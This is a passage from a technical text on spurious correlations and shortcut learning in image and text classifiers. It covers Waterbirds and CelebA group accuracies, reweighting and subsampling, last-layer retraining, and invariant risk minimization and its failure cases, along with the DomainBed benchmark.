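The theory of the two skews predicts that a network will rely on a shortcut when few training examples conflict with it. The Waterbirds dataset allows a test of this on images closer to real photographs. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut is the background. Each image shows a bird cut out of one photograph and pasted onto a picture of a forest, a lake or the ocean, and by design about 95% of the birds have a matching background.

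Experiments on Waterbirds address two disputed questions. The first is whether larger networks do worse on the conflicting examples. The second is whether a network that relies on the background has failed to learn what the birds look like, or has learned it but gives it too little weight.

### Four groups of birds

Waterbirds has four groups, one for each combination of two bird types and two backgrounds. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. The table gives the usual group sizes and the network's accuracy on test images.

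| Group | Training images | Share | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.5% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 86.5% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.9% |

Weighted by the groups' shares of the training data, these accuracies average 98.1%. The average says little about the rare groups, because a network could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose only 1.2 points. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group the model handles worst, which is 72.9% here. For a label $y$ and a shortcut value $a$, it is

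$$\min_{(y,a)} \; P\big(f(X) = y \,\big|\, Y = y,\, A = a\big)$$

If a new environment contains the same four groups in different proportions, accuracy there is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it can't be lower than the worst one. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under one kind of distribution shift, where the mix of groups changes but the kinds of pictures within each group stay the same.

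Many of the same experiments use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 162,770 training images. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. Non-blond women make up 44% of the training images, non-blond men 41%, blond women 14% and blond men 1% (1,387 images). Gender is mainly useful for ruling out blond hair. A classifier that never calls a man blond is wrong about only about 2% of the men, but it can't assume that a woman is blond, because most of the women aren't.

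### Larger models and rare groups

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested how model size affects the rare groups when training gives all groups equal importance. They used reweighting, which divides each example's loss by its group's share $\hat{p}_g$ of the training data:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat{p}_{g_i}}\, \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

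In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land.

For CelebA, they trained small ResNets of increasing width. For Waterbirds, they kept a pretrained ResNet-18 fixed, turned its output into up to 10,000 random features, and trained only the weights on those features. Belkin and colleagues had used the same kind of model to demonstrate double descent.

| Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
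|---|---|---|
| CelebA, narrowest ResNet | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, ResNets with no training errors | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models with no training errors | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew, but worst-group error rose. The large models had the highest test error on blond men and on waterbirds on land, although they had fitted every training image from both groups.

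Larger models had higher worst-group error only when they were trained with reweighting. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the same models without it, worst-group error was high at every size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. Average error still fell with size, to 4.6% and 4.2% respectively. Reweighting had reduced worst-group error in the small models, but the large models lost that benefit.

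### What a large model memorises

A model that can fit every training example can do so in different ways, fitting some examples by a general rule and memorising the rest. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favours the solution with the fewest memorised examples. They tested this on 3,000 artificial training examples, in 10% of which the shortcut conflicted with the label. Each example contained 100 very noisy readings of the intended feature and 100 much cleaner readings of the shortcut.

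The average of the 100 intended readings gives the right label about 84% of the time, so a rule based on it is wrong on about 480 training examples. A model with no training errors would have to memorise those examples. The shortcut readings reveal the shortcut almost perfectly, so a rule based on them is wrong only on the 300 conflicting examples. A large model can therefore memorise fewer examples by using the shortcut.

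A small model can't memorise, so its choice of feature depends on the weighted loss. Reweighting gives the conflicting examples half the total weight. The shortcut rule is then wrong on 50% of the weight and the intended rule on 16%, so the small model does better with the intended feature. The experimental results fit this reasoning. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. With the shortcut replaced by noise, or with all groups the same size, large models had the lowest worst-group error.

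The proof uses a linear model with an intended feature, a shortcut and many coordinates of pure noise. Each training example has its own noise pattern, nearly perpendicular to the others, so the model can memorise an example by putting weight on its pattern without affecting its other answers. Each memorised example adds a similar amount to the squared norm of the weights, so a preference for small norms becomes a preference for memorising few examples. If the shortcut conflicts with the label in one example in 2,001 and the intended feature is noisy enough, a sufficiently large model has a worst-group error of at least two-thirds. A reweighted model without the noise coordinates has a worst-group error below one-quarter.

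Conflicting examples make up 5% of Waterbirds, far more than the theorem allows. The account also assumes that the intended feature is noisier than the shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that in Waterbirds and CelebA the intended feature fully predicts the label. Sagawa and colleagues accept that their assumption may not always hold. They suggest that a network could also fail to learn an accurate rule based on the intended feature because that rule needs larger weights, an explanation close to the geometric skew. The assumption may still be reasonable for their own Waterbirds experiment, because the features from a fixed network trained on other photographs could easily be a noisy measure of bird type.

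### Discarding images works better than reweighting them

Subsampling also balances the groups, but by discarding images. It keeps every image in the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 in CelebA.

With subsampling, larger models had lower average error and lower worst-group error. On CelebA, a large model trained on the 5,548 subsampled images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, against 25.6% for the best reweighted model, which used all the images. Their average errors were almost the same, 11.1% and 11.3%. Both are well above the 4.6% average error of a large model with ordinary training, so the lower error for blond men came with higher error for other groups.

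The memorisation account explains the surprising result that a model does better with less than 4% of the data. In the artificial data, subsampling leaves 150 examples in each group, or 600 in total. The shortcut rule is still wrong on 300 of them, while the intended rule is now wrong on only about 95, so even a large model has fewer examples to memorise if it uses the intended feature.

Reweighting doesn't change these counts. Multiplying an example's loss by 62, like repeating the example, affects the course of training but not the maximum-margin classifier that a linear model approaches. A strong penalty on large weights can make reweighting useful again, because the model no longer fits every example. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models but did little for models trained without reweighting. On CelebA, a small model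 still did best.

### Model size under ordinary training

Reweighting and subsampling require group labels, which most datasets lack. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) therefore varied model size under ordinary training. They tested several families of image networks on Waterbirds and two CelebA tasks, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut in MultiNLI is the presence of words such as "no" and "never", which are common in contradictions.

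Larger models did not do worse on the rare groups in any of these settings. Larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% less worst-group error than a pretrained ResNet-18. Size made little difference on CelebA, or for networks trained from random starting weights.

These findings are compatible with Sagawa and colleagues' results, which also showed no clear harm from size under ordinary training. The findings rule out a general claim that overparametrised networks rely more on shortcuts. The coloured-digit experiment by Dagaev and colleagues, in which the larger network did worse, is one case among several. But size alone did not fix low worst-group accuracy either. Pham and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds for ordinary training, compared with 84.6% for group DRO, a method that uses group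 labels to concentrate training on whichever group has the highest loss.

Kirichenko and colleagues later found that pretraining mattered more than network size. When they trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 6.9% starting from random weights and 74.9% starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet. On CelebA, which is much larger, the gap was smaller, with accuracies of 39.8% and 46.9%. One plausible reason is that the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds are too few for a network to learn what distinguishes the birds, while a pretrained network already has useful features and so relies less on the background.

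Ordinary training also gives unstable results on rare groups. When Kirichenko and colleagues increased weight decay tenfold, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 74.9% to 24.1%, while average accuracy fell only from 98.1% to 94.4%. We can therefore conclude little from small differences between published baselines.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting, leaves most of the trained network alone:

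1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the full, unbalanced training set.
2. Remove the last layer and freeze the rest. For each picture, the frozen part of a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 numbers.
3. Take held-out images with group labels and subsample them so that all groups are equally large. For Waterbirds this gives about 500 images.
4. Fit a new last layer to these images by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.
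5. Repeat step 4 with ten random balanced selections and average the resulting weights.

The penalty helps because there are about four times as many features as images. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.9% to 87.7%. The full results also include MultiNLI and CivilComments. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the shortcut is the mention of groups such as Muslims or women.

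| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy fell because it weights the groups by their training proportions, and the shortcut helps at those proportions. The worst-group results were close to those of group DRO, which scored 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. However, group DRO needs group labels for the whole training set.

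The new last layer can only reweight existing features, so its success on Waterbirds means that those features already contained information about the birds and that the old last layer had given it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing networks on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

| Training pictures | Test on full pictures | Test on birds on grey |
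|---|---|---|
| Background matches half the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row had no conflicting examples in training and did badly on whole pictures, but it recognised birds on grey almost as well as a network trained only on those images. In these networks, the score for a whole picture was roughly the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone. A strong background score could outweigh a correct bird score, much as in the cow-on-sand example with weights of 2 and 1.

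Networks have no inherent bias towards backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the shortcut. When bird and background always matched in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on full pictures and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds.

### Where the intended features came from

The frozen features could come from pretraining, from the training data or from both. Kirichenko and colleagues separated these sources by varying how they trained the frozen layers. Each percentage is the worst-group accuracy after they refitted the last layer on balanced held-out images.

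| Training of the frozen part | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset itself | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The dataset itself only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, most of the information about birds came from ImageNet. A network never trained on Waterbirds already had nearly all the features needed, while one trained only on Waterbirds had few of them. On CelebA, the network learned useful hair features from the skewed data. CelebA is therefore better evidence that a network can learn an intended feature through ordinary training and then underuse it.

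Experiments without pretraining show more clearly what a network can learn from skewed data. Kirichenko and colleagues again used images that joined a digit to a photograph, this time with the vehicle in the photograph as the intended feature. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the network with a new last layer recognised the vehicles almost as accurately as one trained on the vehicles alone, but not when the digit always matched. The network had learned about vehicles from the few conflicting images, even though its original last layer relied heavily on the digit.

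A network can score well after refitting even if training didn't teach it the feature, because features learned for one task can be useful for another. As a check, the researchers trained a network on the digits 0 and 1 alone and then refitted its last layer to tell coats from dresses. It scored 92.1%, and the same procedure gave 61.4% on cars and trucks. Networks trained on joined images in which the digit always matched the label had about the same accuracy after refitting as this check, for both clothes and vehicles. This agrees with Shah and colleagues' finding that networks ignore the vehicle when the digit is a perfect predictor.

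The same caution applies to a version of Colored MNIST with five classes and five colours. When colour always matched the class in training, a small convolutional network had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, and refitting the last layer raised it to 77.3%. When colour matched the class 95% of the time, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% of a network trained with random colours.

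*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) proves, for a simplified network without nonlinear activations, that ordinary training learns the intended and the shortcut feature at the same time. If the shortcut has the stronger average correlation with the label, its weight stays larger throughout training, but the intended feature still grows as long as its own correlation with the label is meaningful. The two coordinates in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR rule have no such correlation, so the result doesn't apply to that task.

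For some features, changing the last layer is not enough. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, and a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape in only 21.4% of such cases. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted its last layer on a version of ImageNet in which style transfer had removed the useful texture. This raised the share to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% when the whole network was trained on those images. The reliance on texture therefore lay partly in the earlier layers.

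### What the balanced images add

The bird can't be identified as the intended feature from the ordinary training set, because the background also predicts the label there. A balanced set removes this ambiguity, and even a small one is useful. Kirichenko and colleagues trained all the layers of an ImageNet-pretrained network on the balanced held-out images alone, and it reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA.

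It also matters whether the frozen part has already fitted the balanced images. On CelebA, refitting the last layer with a balanced selection of the original training images gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.7%, against 88.3% with held-out images. Kirichenko and colleagues then removed all blond men from the first stage of training, so the frozen part never learned from them, and used them only to refit the last layer. Worst-group accuracy still rose to 89.0%.

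Memorisation would explain this result. If a network has memorised its training images of blond men, it classifies them correctly using details that new images don't share. Refitting the last layer on those images may give weight to the memorised details instead of hair colour. Refitting it on images the network hasn't already fitted avoids this problem.

### Skin lesions and coloured patches

Le and colleagues tried the method on photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration archive, where the task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Nearly half of the benign training images show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do. The researchers pasted patches into malignant images to create the missing group for the refitting and test sets.

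| Group | Ordinary training | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Benign without patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Malignant without patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant with pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues track the group that had the lowest accuracy before refitting. Its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, a gain of 21 points. After refitting, a different group had the lowest accuracy, at 77.7%, so worst-group accuracy as usually defined rose by 13 points.

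Label imbalance is a likelier main cause of the missed cancers than the patches. The training set has 14,445 benign images and only 1,914 malignant ones, whereas pasting a patch into a malignant image hardly changed the ordinary network's accuracy, which was about 65% either way. The balanced set evens out the labels as well as the patches, and after refitting, the network found more of the malignant lesions but misjudged more of the benign ones. Much of the improvement may therefore come from correcting the label imbalance.

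The network still used patches after refitting, because its accuracy for both labels was higher with a patch than without one. The new layer may have learned to distinguish pasted patches from real ones, since all the patches on malignant images were pasted.

Le and colleagues also examined which parts of a picture activated individual units in the last hidden layer. Some units responded to the lesion and others to the patch, and refitting could keep the lesion units and drop the patch units. But other units responded to the lesion only when there was no patch, and to the patch when there was one. Refitting the last layer can change the weight on such a unit but not what the unit responds to. They warn that the maps used in this analysis may be inaccurate and that the result may not extend to other datasets. Still, it is evidence that a network can learn the intended features without cleanly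 separating them from the shortcut.

### Eight images per group

Medical datasets often have far fewer conflicting examples than Waterbirds. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several correction methods under such conditions. Most of their datasets had 800 training images, with eight in each rare group. They trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights and reused training images to retrain the last layer so that no method had extra data.

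One of the other methods, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), creates new conflicting examples. A generative model alters each picture until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered picture goes into the training set with its original label. In this study, the teacher was a classifier trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert.

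The table gives worst-group accuracies for datasets in which the shortcut matched the label 98% of the time.

| Task | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Last layer, balanced training images | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 1.8% | 4.8% | 88.3% |
| Smiling or not | Strength of a watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 51.2% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 52.1% |
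| Cancer in tissue samples | Hospital's colour tint | 9.2% | 23.0% | 45.9% |

Retraining the last layer on eight images per group achieved little in most of these tasks. One reason Delzer and Bender give is that eight images can't represent a varied group such as blond men. Another is that in most cases the network already classified all 32 balanced images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and training had almost nothing to correct. The method did better on photographs of ovarian follicles, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%. The smallest group in that task had 93 training images, and the network still made errors on the balanced set.

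They also suggest that the last layer may be the wrong place to correct simple features such as brightness, which earlier layers may separate better. Their results count against this explanation for the squares. CFKD also retrained only the last layer, starting from the same network, and reached 88.3%. The frozen layers must therefore have encoded the square's brightness, and a good enough set of conflicting examples was missing.

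CFKD was not always better. In a version of the tissue task with only one rare group, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while retraining on balanced training images raised it to 60.5%. With only two validation images in each rare group, choosing settings was partly luck for all the methods.

The study doesn't contradict Kirichenko and colleagues' results, because it changed several conditions they had found important. It used no pretraining, very few conflicting examples and no held-out images for the last layer. It also kept training the original last layer without a penalty, whereas they trained a new one with a penalty.

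### When nobody has labelled the groups

Building a balanced set normally requires someone to know the shortcut and label it. Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups automatically by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced each decision. This worked well for background brightness but didn't produce usable labels for gender in the blond-hair task, where the clusters often reflected background colour instead.

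In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) refit the last layer on held-out images chosen by the network's loss on them. For each label, they take equal numbers of images with the highest and lowest loss. On Waterbirds and CelebA, images from the rare groups were more common among those with high loss, so the selection was more balanced than the original data. The method depends on this pattern, but a high loss can also come from a wrong label or an unusually difficult image, which are unrelated to the shortcut.

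Selecting by loss has an advantage when there is more than one shortcut. Ghaznavi and colleagues built images in which a photograph determined the label, while the colour and the style of a second picture below it were both shortcuts. Only the style had group labels. Balancing the data by style doesn't balance it by colour, so a network can stop relying on style and keep relying on colour. In their tests, methods that made less use of the style labels were better at reducing reliance on both.

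## Invariant risk minimization and DomainBed: looking for shape with several training environments

Balancing the groups requires someone to know the shortcut, or to find the images that conflict with it. Many datasets come with other information, such as which hospital, camera or year each picture came from. In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in the first training environment and 90% in the second, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both. Pooling the pictures hides the change between environments and leaves colour as the better predictor. Keeping the environments separate reveals that only colour's link to the label changes. A method that keeps only the stable links would choose shape without anyone having to identify colour as the shortcut.

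Arjovsky and colleagues developed such a method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM).

### The objective and its practical version

IRM treats the network as a feature extractor $\Phi$ followed by a last layer $w$, and looks for

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

The sum is the total loss over the training environments, much as in ordinary training. The condition after it requires the last layer to be optimal for these features in each environment separately.

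If $\Phi$ outputs only colour, the best last layer gives log-odds of 1.39 in the first environment and 2.20 in the second. No single last layer is best in both, so colour fails the condition. If $\Phi$ outputs only shape, the best last layer gives log-odds of 1.10 in both, so shape meets the condition. An extractor that gives the same output for every picture also meets it, but its loss is 0.69 per picture against 0.56 for shape, so minimising the loss selects shape.

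Arjovsky and colleagues connect stability with causation. In one of their examples, $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The noise in $Y$ has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best prediction of $Y$ from both quantities gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. The best prediction from $X_1$ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both, and still works if someone sets $X_2$ to a million. Colour is like $X_2$ because the label determines it, apart from random switches.

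Checking the condition exactly would mean fitting a new last layer for every environment at every training step. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R_e(w\cdot\Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big]$$

- $\Phi$ is now the whole network, and for two labels it outputs a single score.
- $w$ is a fixed multiplier of 1. If training could change it, the network could shrink its features and enlarge the last layer to match, which would remove the penalty without altering any prediction.
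- The gradient measures how fast the loss in environment $e$ would change if one multiplied all the scores by slightly more or less than 1. A gradient of zero means that rescaling the scores would bring no improvement there.
- $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ the method is ordinary training.

The penalty needs a large weight to favour shape over colour. Suppose the network uses colour alone, with log-odds of 1.73, the best value for the pooled data. It then assigns a probability of 0.85 to the label indicated by colour, and the gradient in an environment where colour indicates the correct label a fraction $q$ of the time is $1.73 \times (0.85 - q)$. The gradient is 0.087 in the first environment and −0.087 in the second, so the squares add up to 0.015. The losses add up to 0.85, against 1.12 for a network that uses shape and has no penalty. Shape therefore has the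 lower total only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 19.

On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 70.8% in the training environments and 66.9% in the test environment. Ordinary training scored 17.1% in the test environment, and a network given only grey digits scored 73.0%. IRM had lower training accuracy than ordinary training, as expected for a network that ignores colour.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out a weakness in the score. Arjovsky and colleagues tried many random settings for IRM and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, so test accuracy influenced their choice. They did not tune the ordinary network in this way.

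### A wrong predictor that passes the penalty

Kamath and colleagues also show that IRMv1 can miss the invariant predictor even with unlimited data. They reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, so that shape, colour and label are each +1 or −1, and use half the squared difference between score and label as the loss. With the original Colored MNIST percentages, a heavily weighted penalty leads to the right solution, which depends only on shape.

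In the next version of the example, shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in both training environments, while colour does so 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Shape is now the better predictor, so the task looks easier. Under the full IRM objective, the predictor gives a score of 0.8 when shape indicates +1 and −0.8 when it indicates −1.

For IRMv1, let $a$ be the score when shape and colour both indicate +1, and $b$ the score when shape indicates +1 and colour −1. The opposite pictures get the opposite scores. If colour is wrong in a share $\beta$ of the pictures, the penalty is zero when

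$$a^2(0.9 - 0.8\beta) + b^2(0.1 + 0.8\beta) = a(0.9 - \beta) + b(\beta - 0.1)$$

For this to hold at two different values of $\beta$, the terms that contain $\beta$ must balance separately, which gives

$$0.8\,(a^2 - b^2) = a - b$$

One way to satisfy this is $a = b$. The first equation then gives $a = b = 0.8$, the intended solution, or $a = b = 0$, which predicts nothing. The other way is $a + b = 1.25$, which gives $a = 0.956$ and $b = 0.294$, or the same values swapped. The predictor with these scores depends on colour as well as shape, yet its penalty is zero.

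| Predictor | Loss, colour right 80% | Loss, colour right 75% | Loss, colour right 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM objective | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 selects the wrong predictor because that predictor has a lower training loss. In the reversed environment, IRMv1 does worse than ordinary training. Extra training environments don't help as long as colour predicts the label correctly more than 72% of the time in each, since the same scores satisfy the equation for every $\beta$.

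The penalty fails here because it tests only whether rescaling all the scores together would help. In the 80% environment, the average label is 0.946 among pictures where both features indicate +1, so the score of 0.956 is slightly too high. Where shape indicates +1 and colour indicates −1, the average label is 0.385, so the score of 0.294 is too low. The two errors cancel in the gradient. A more flexible last layer could correct them separately, which is why the full objective rules out this predictor.

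Only the predictors' confidence suffers in this example. All three follow shape when the features conflict, so each is correct 90% of the time in every environment. Kamath and colleagues also trained real networks on coloured digits with these percentages, using 100 random choices of settings. IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss, whereas IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss with the original percentages.

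Finite data cause a further difficulty. Shape might predict the label correctly in 75.5% of the sample from one environment and 74.5% of the sample from another, so a method that required exact stability would reject shape along with colour. The penalty weight $\lambda$ therefore has to be large enough to suppress colour but small enough to keep shape despite sampling noise, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

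### How many environments are enough

Colored MNIST has a single shortcut, whereas photographs from two hospitals can differ in many ways. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, work out how many environments IRM needs when there are many such differences. In their model, the label shifts the intended features by a fixed amount and the shortcut features by an amount that depends on the environment. All the features contain Gaussian noise.

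Suppose the input is a linear mixture of these features and the extractor is also linear. If there are more training environments than shortcut features, IRM then recovers the intended rule, apart from degenerate cases. With as many environments as shortcut features, or fewer, IRM's best solution uses shortcut features and has a lower training loss than the intended rule.

An example with two shortcuts and two training environments shows why. Suppose the label shifts colour by 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second, and shifts the background by 2 in the first and 1 in the second. Neither shortcut is stable, but their sum shifts by 3 in both environments. If the noise is also the same, the same last layer is optimal for the sum in both, so IRM accepts the sum. In a new environment that reversed both shifts, the sum would predict the wrong label. A third training environment where both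 shifts were 1 would show that the sum is unstable, because the sum would shift by 2 there.

Colored MNIST has enough environments, with two for its one shortcut, although its data are not Gaussian. The requirement is much harder to meet for photographs, and each new source of pictures can also bring new kinds of variation. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) constructs a test where this happens, Rotated-Colored MNIST. Each added environment has its own rotation angle and its own link between colour and label, while the total number of pictures stays fixed.

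Arjovsky and colleagues left the nonlinear case open, and Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the problem is worse when the feature extractor can be nonlinear. They construct a network that uses only the intended features on inputs close to the training environments, and all the features everywhere else. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of shortcut features grows, so in high dimensions it looks like an excellent solution. In an environment far enough from all the training ones, its predictions match those of an ordinarily trained network on almost every input. If the shortcuts are also reversed strongly enough there, its error rate is close to 100%.

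This proves that the IRMv1 objective does not exclude such a network, but not that gradient descent would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction needs environments that barely overlap. Colored MNIST's environments overlap more, because each contains all four combinations of shape and colour.

### The features that training starts from

Even when the objective favours the right solution, gradient descent may not reach it. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, by Jianyu Zhang and two contributors to the original IRM paper, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, compares several starting points on Colored MNIST. The table gives accuracy in the reversed environment, where a network trained without colour scored 72.1%.

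| Starting point | IRMv1 | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 54.0% | 27.3% |
| Ordinary training first | 68.9% | 27.3% |
| Rich features, all layers trained further | 66.5% | 43.4% |
| Rich features, frozen | 69.9% | 35.6% |

When trained from random initialisation, IRMv1 hardly beat guessing at any of five penalty weights between 1,000 and 100,000. Eight other OOD generalisation methods also failed from random initialisation. A period of ordinary training first helps, presumably because the network then has features for both colour and shape before the penalty starts to affect which it uses. But the result depended heavily on the length of that period, and training for too long could lower accuracy by more than 20 points.

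The penalties were also too weak to keep the networks at a good solution. The researchers started six methods from a network that had learned shape from uncoloured digits, and gave each method its largest penalty weight. Accuracy in the reversed environment still fell during training because the networks came to rely on colour. One reason may be the kind of wrong solution that Kamath and colleagues found.

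The remedy in the same paper is to build a varied set of features before applying IRM:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way. On Colored MNIST it mostly follows colour.
2. Divide the training pictures into those it gets right and those it gets wrong, and train a new network to do well on whichever of the groups has the higher loss. Colour gives the wrong answer for most of the second group, so the new network has to use something else.
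3. Train a final network to reproduce the answers of both earlier networks, with a separate last layer for each. Its shared features must then cover colour and shape.

These features don't determine which rule is right. Ordinary training on them scored only 35.6%, so the IRM penalty was still mainly responsible for rejecting colour. IRMv1 on the frozen rich features also worked on the "inverse" dataset, where shape is the better predictor. It scored 80.3%, against 71.7% for ordinary training on the same features. A rival method, which assumes that the second-easiest feature is the intended one, fell from 70.9% on the original dataset to 51.0% on the inverse one.

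The researchers again chose the settings for all these Colored MNIST scores by looking at test results. For Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals, they also report scores for settings chosen using only data from the training hospitals. Ordinary training scored 66.6% at a new hospital, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points between runs. On frozen rich features, ordinary training scored 78.2% and IRMv1 scored 78.0%, so the IRM penalty added nothing to the gain from the features.

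Step 2 needs a first network that makes mistakes. *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* includes a version of Colored MNIST where colour always matches the training labels, so there are no misclassified pictures to group. The paper proposes DOREEN, which doesn't depend on errors because it trains two networks together and penalises similarity between their features. But even if the networks learn shape features, a search for stable features gives no reason to reject colour, which is perfectly stable across the training environments and more accurate than shape.

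### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had proposed many methods that learn from several environments, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods, including ordinary training and IRM, in a common test suite called DomainBed. Its seven datasets include Colored MNIST, rotated digits, the wildlife-camera pictures from Beery and colleagues' study, and PACS, which combines photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

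Each environment served in turn as the test environment while the networks trained on the others. For every method and test environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the entire study three times with new random choices. In all they trained 45,900 networks. They chose among the 20 combinations in three ways:

- **Training-environment data:** hold back a fifth of each training environment, pool these pictures, and take the network with the highest accuracy on them.
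- **A left-out environment:** train without one of the training environments, measure accuracy on it, do the same for each of the others, and take the settings with the best average.
- **Test-environment data:** take the network with the highest accuracy on held-back pictures from the test environment.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't regard the last option as a valid benchmark, because in real use nobody has labelled data from the new environment. They limited it to one measurement per combination, at the end of training.

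| Settings chosen on | Colored MNIST, ERM | Colored MNIST, IRM | All seven datasets, ERM | All seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment data | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| A left-out environment | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Test-environment data | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

The Colored MNIST figures are averages over three test environments of very different difficulty. The separate scores show where the methods differ.

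| Test environment | ERM, training data | IRM, training data | ERM, test data | IRM, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour right 90% of the time | 72.7% | 72.0% | 72.3% | 72.7% |
| Colour right 80% of the time | 73.2% | 73.2% | 73.1% | 72.8% |
| Colour right 10% of the time | 10.0% | 10.1% | 30.0% | 65.2% |

In the first row, the networks trained on the 80% and 10% environments. Colour is right only 45% of the time in that pooled data, so ordinary training learns shape without any help. In the second row, the pooled figure is 50%, so colour is useless. Only the last row has the original arrangement, where colour predicts the label well in both training environments. There, both methods scored about 10% when their settings were chosen on training-environment data, which is what a network that uses only colour would score.

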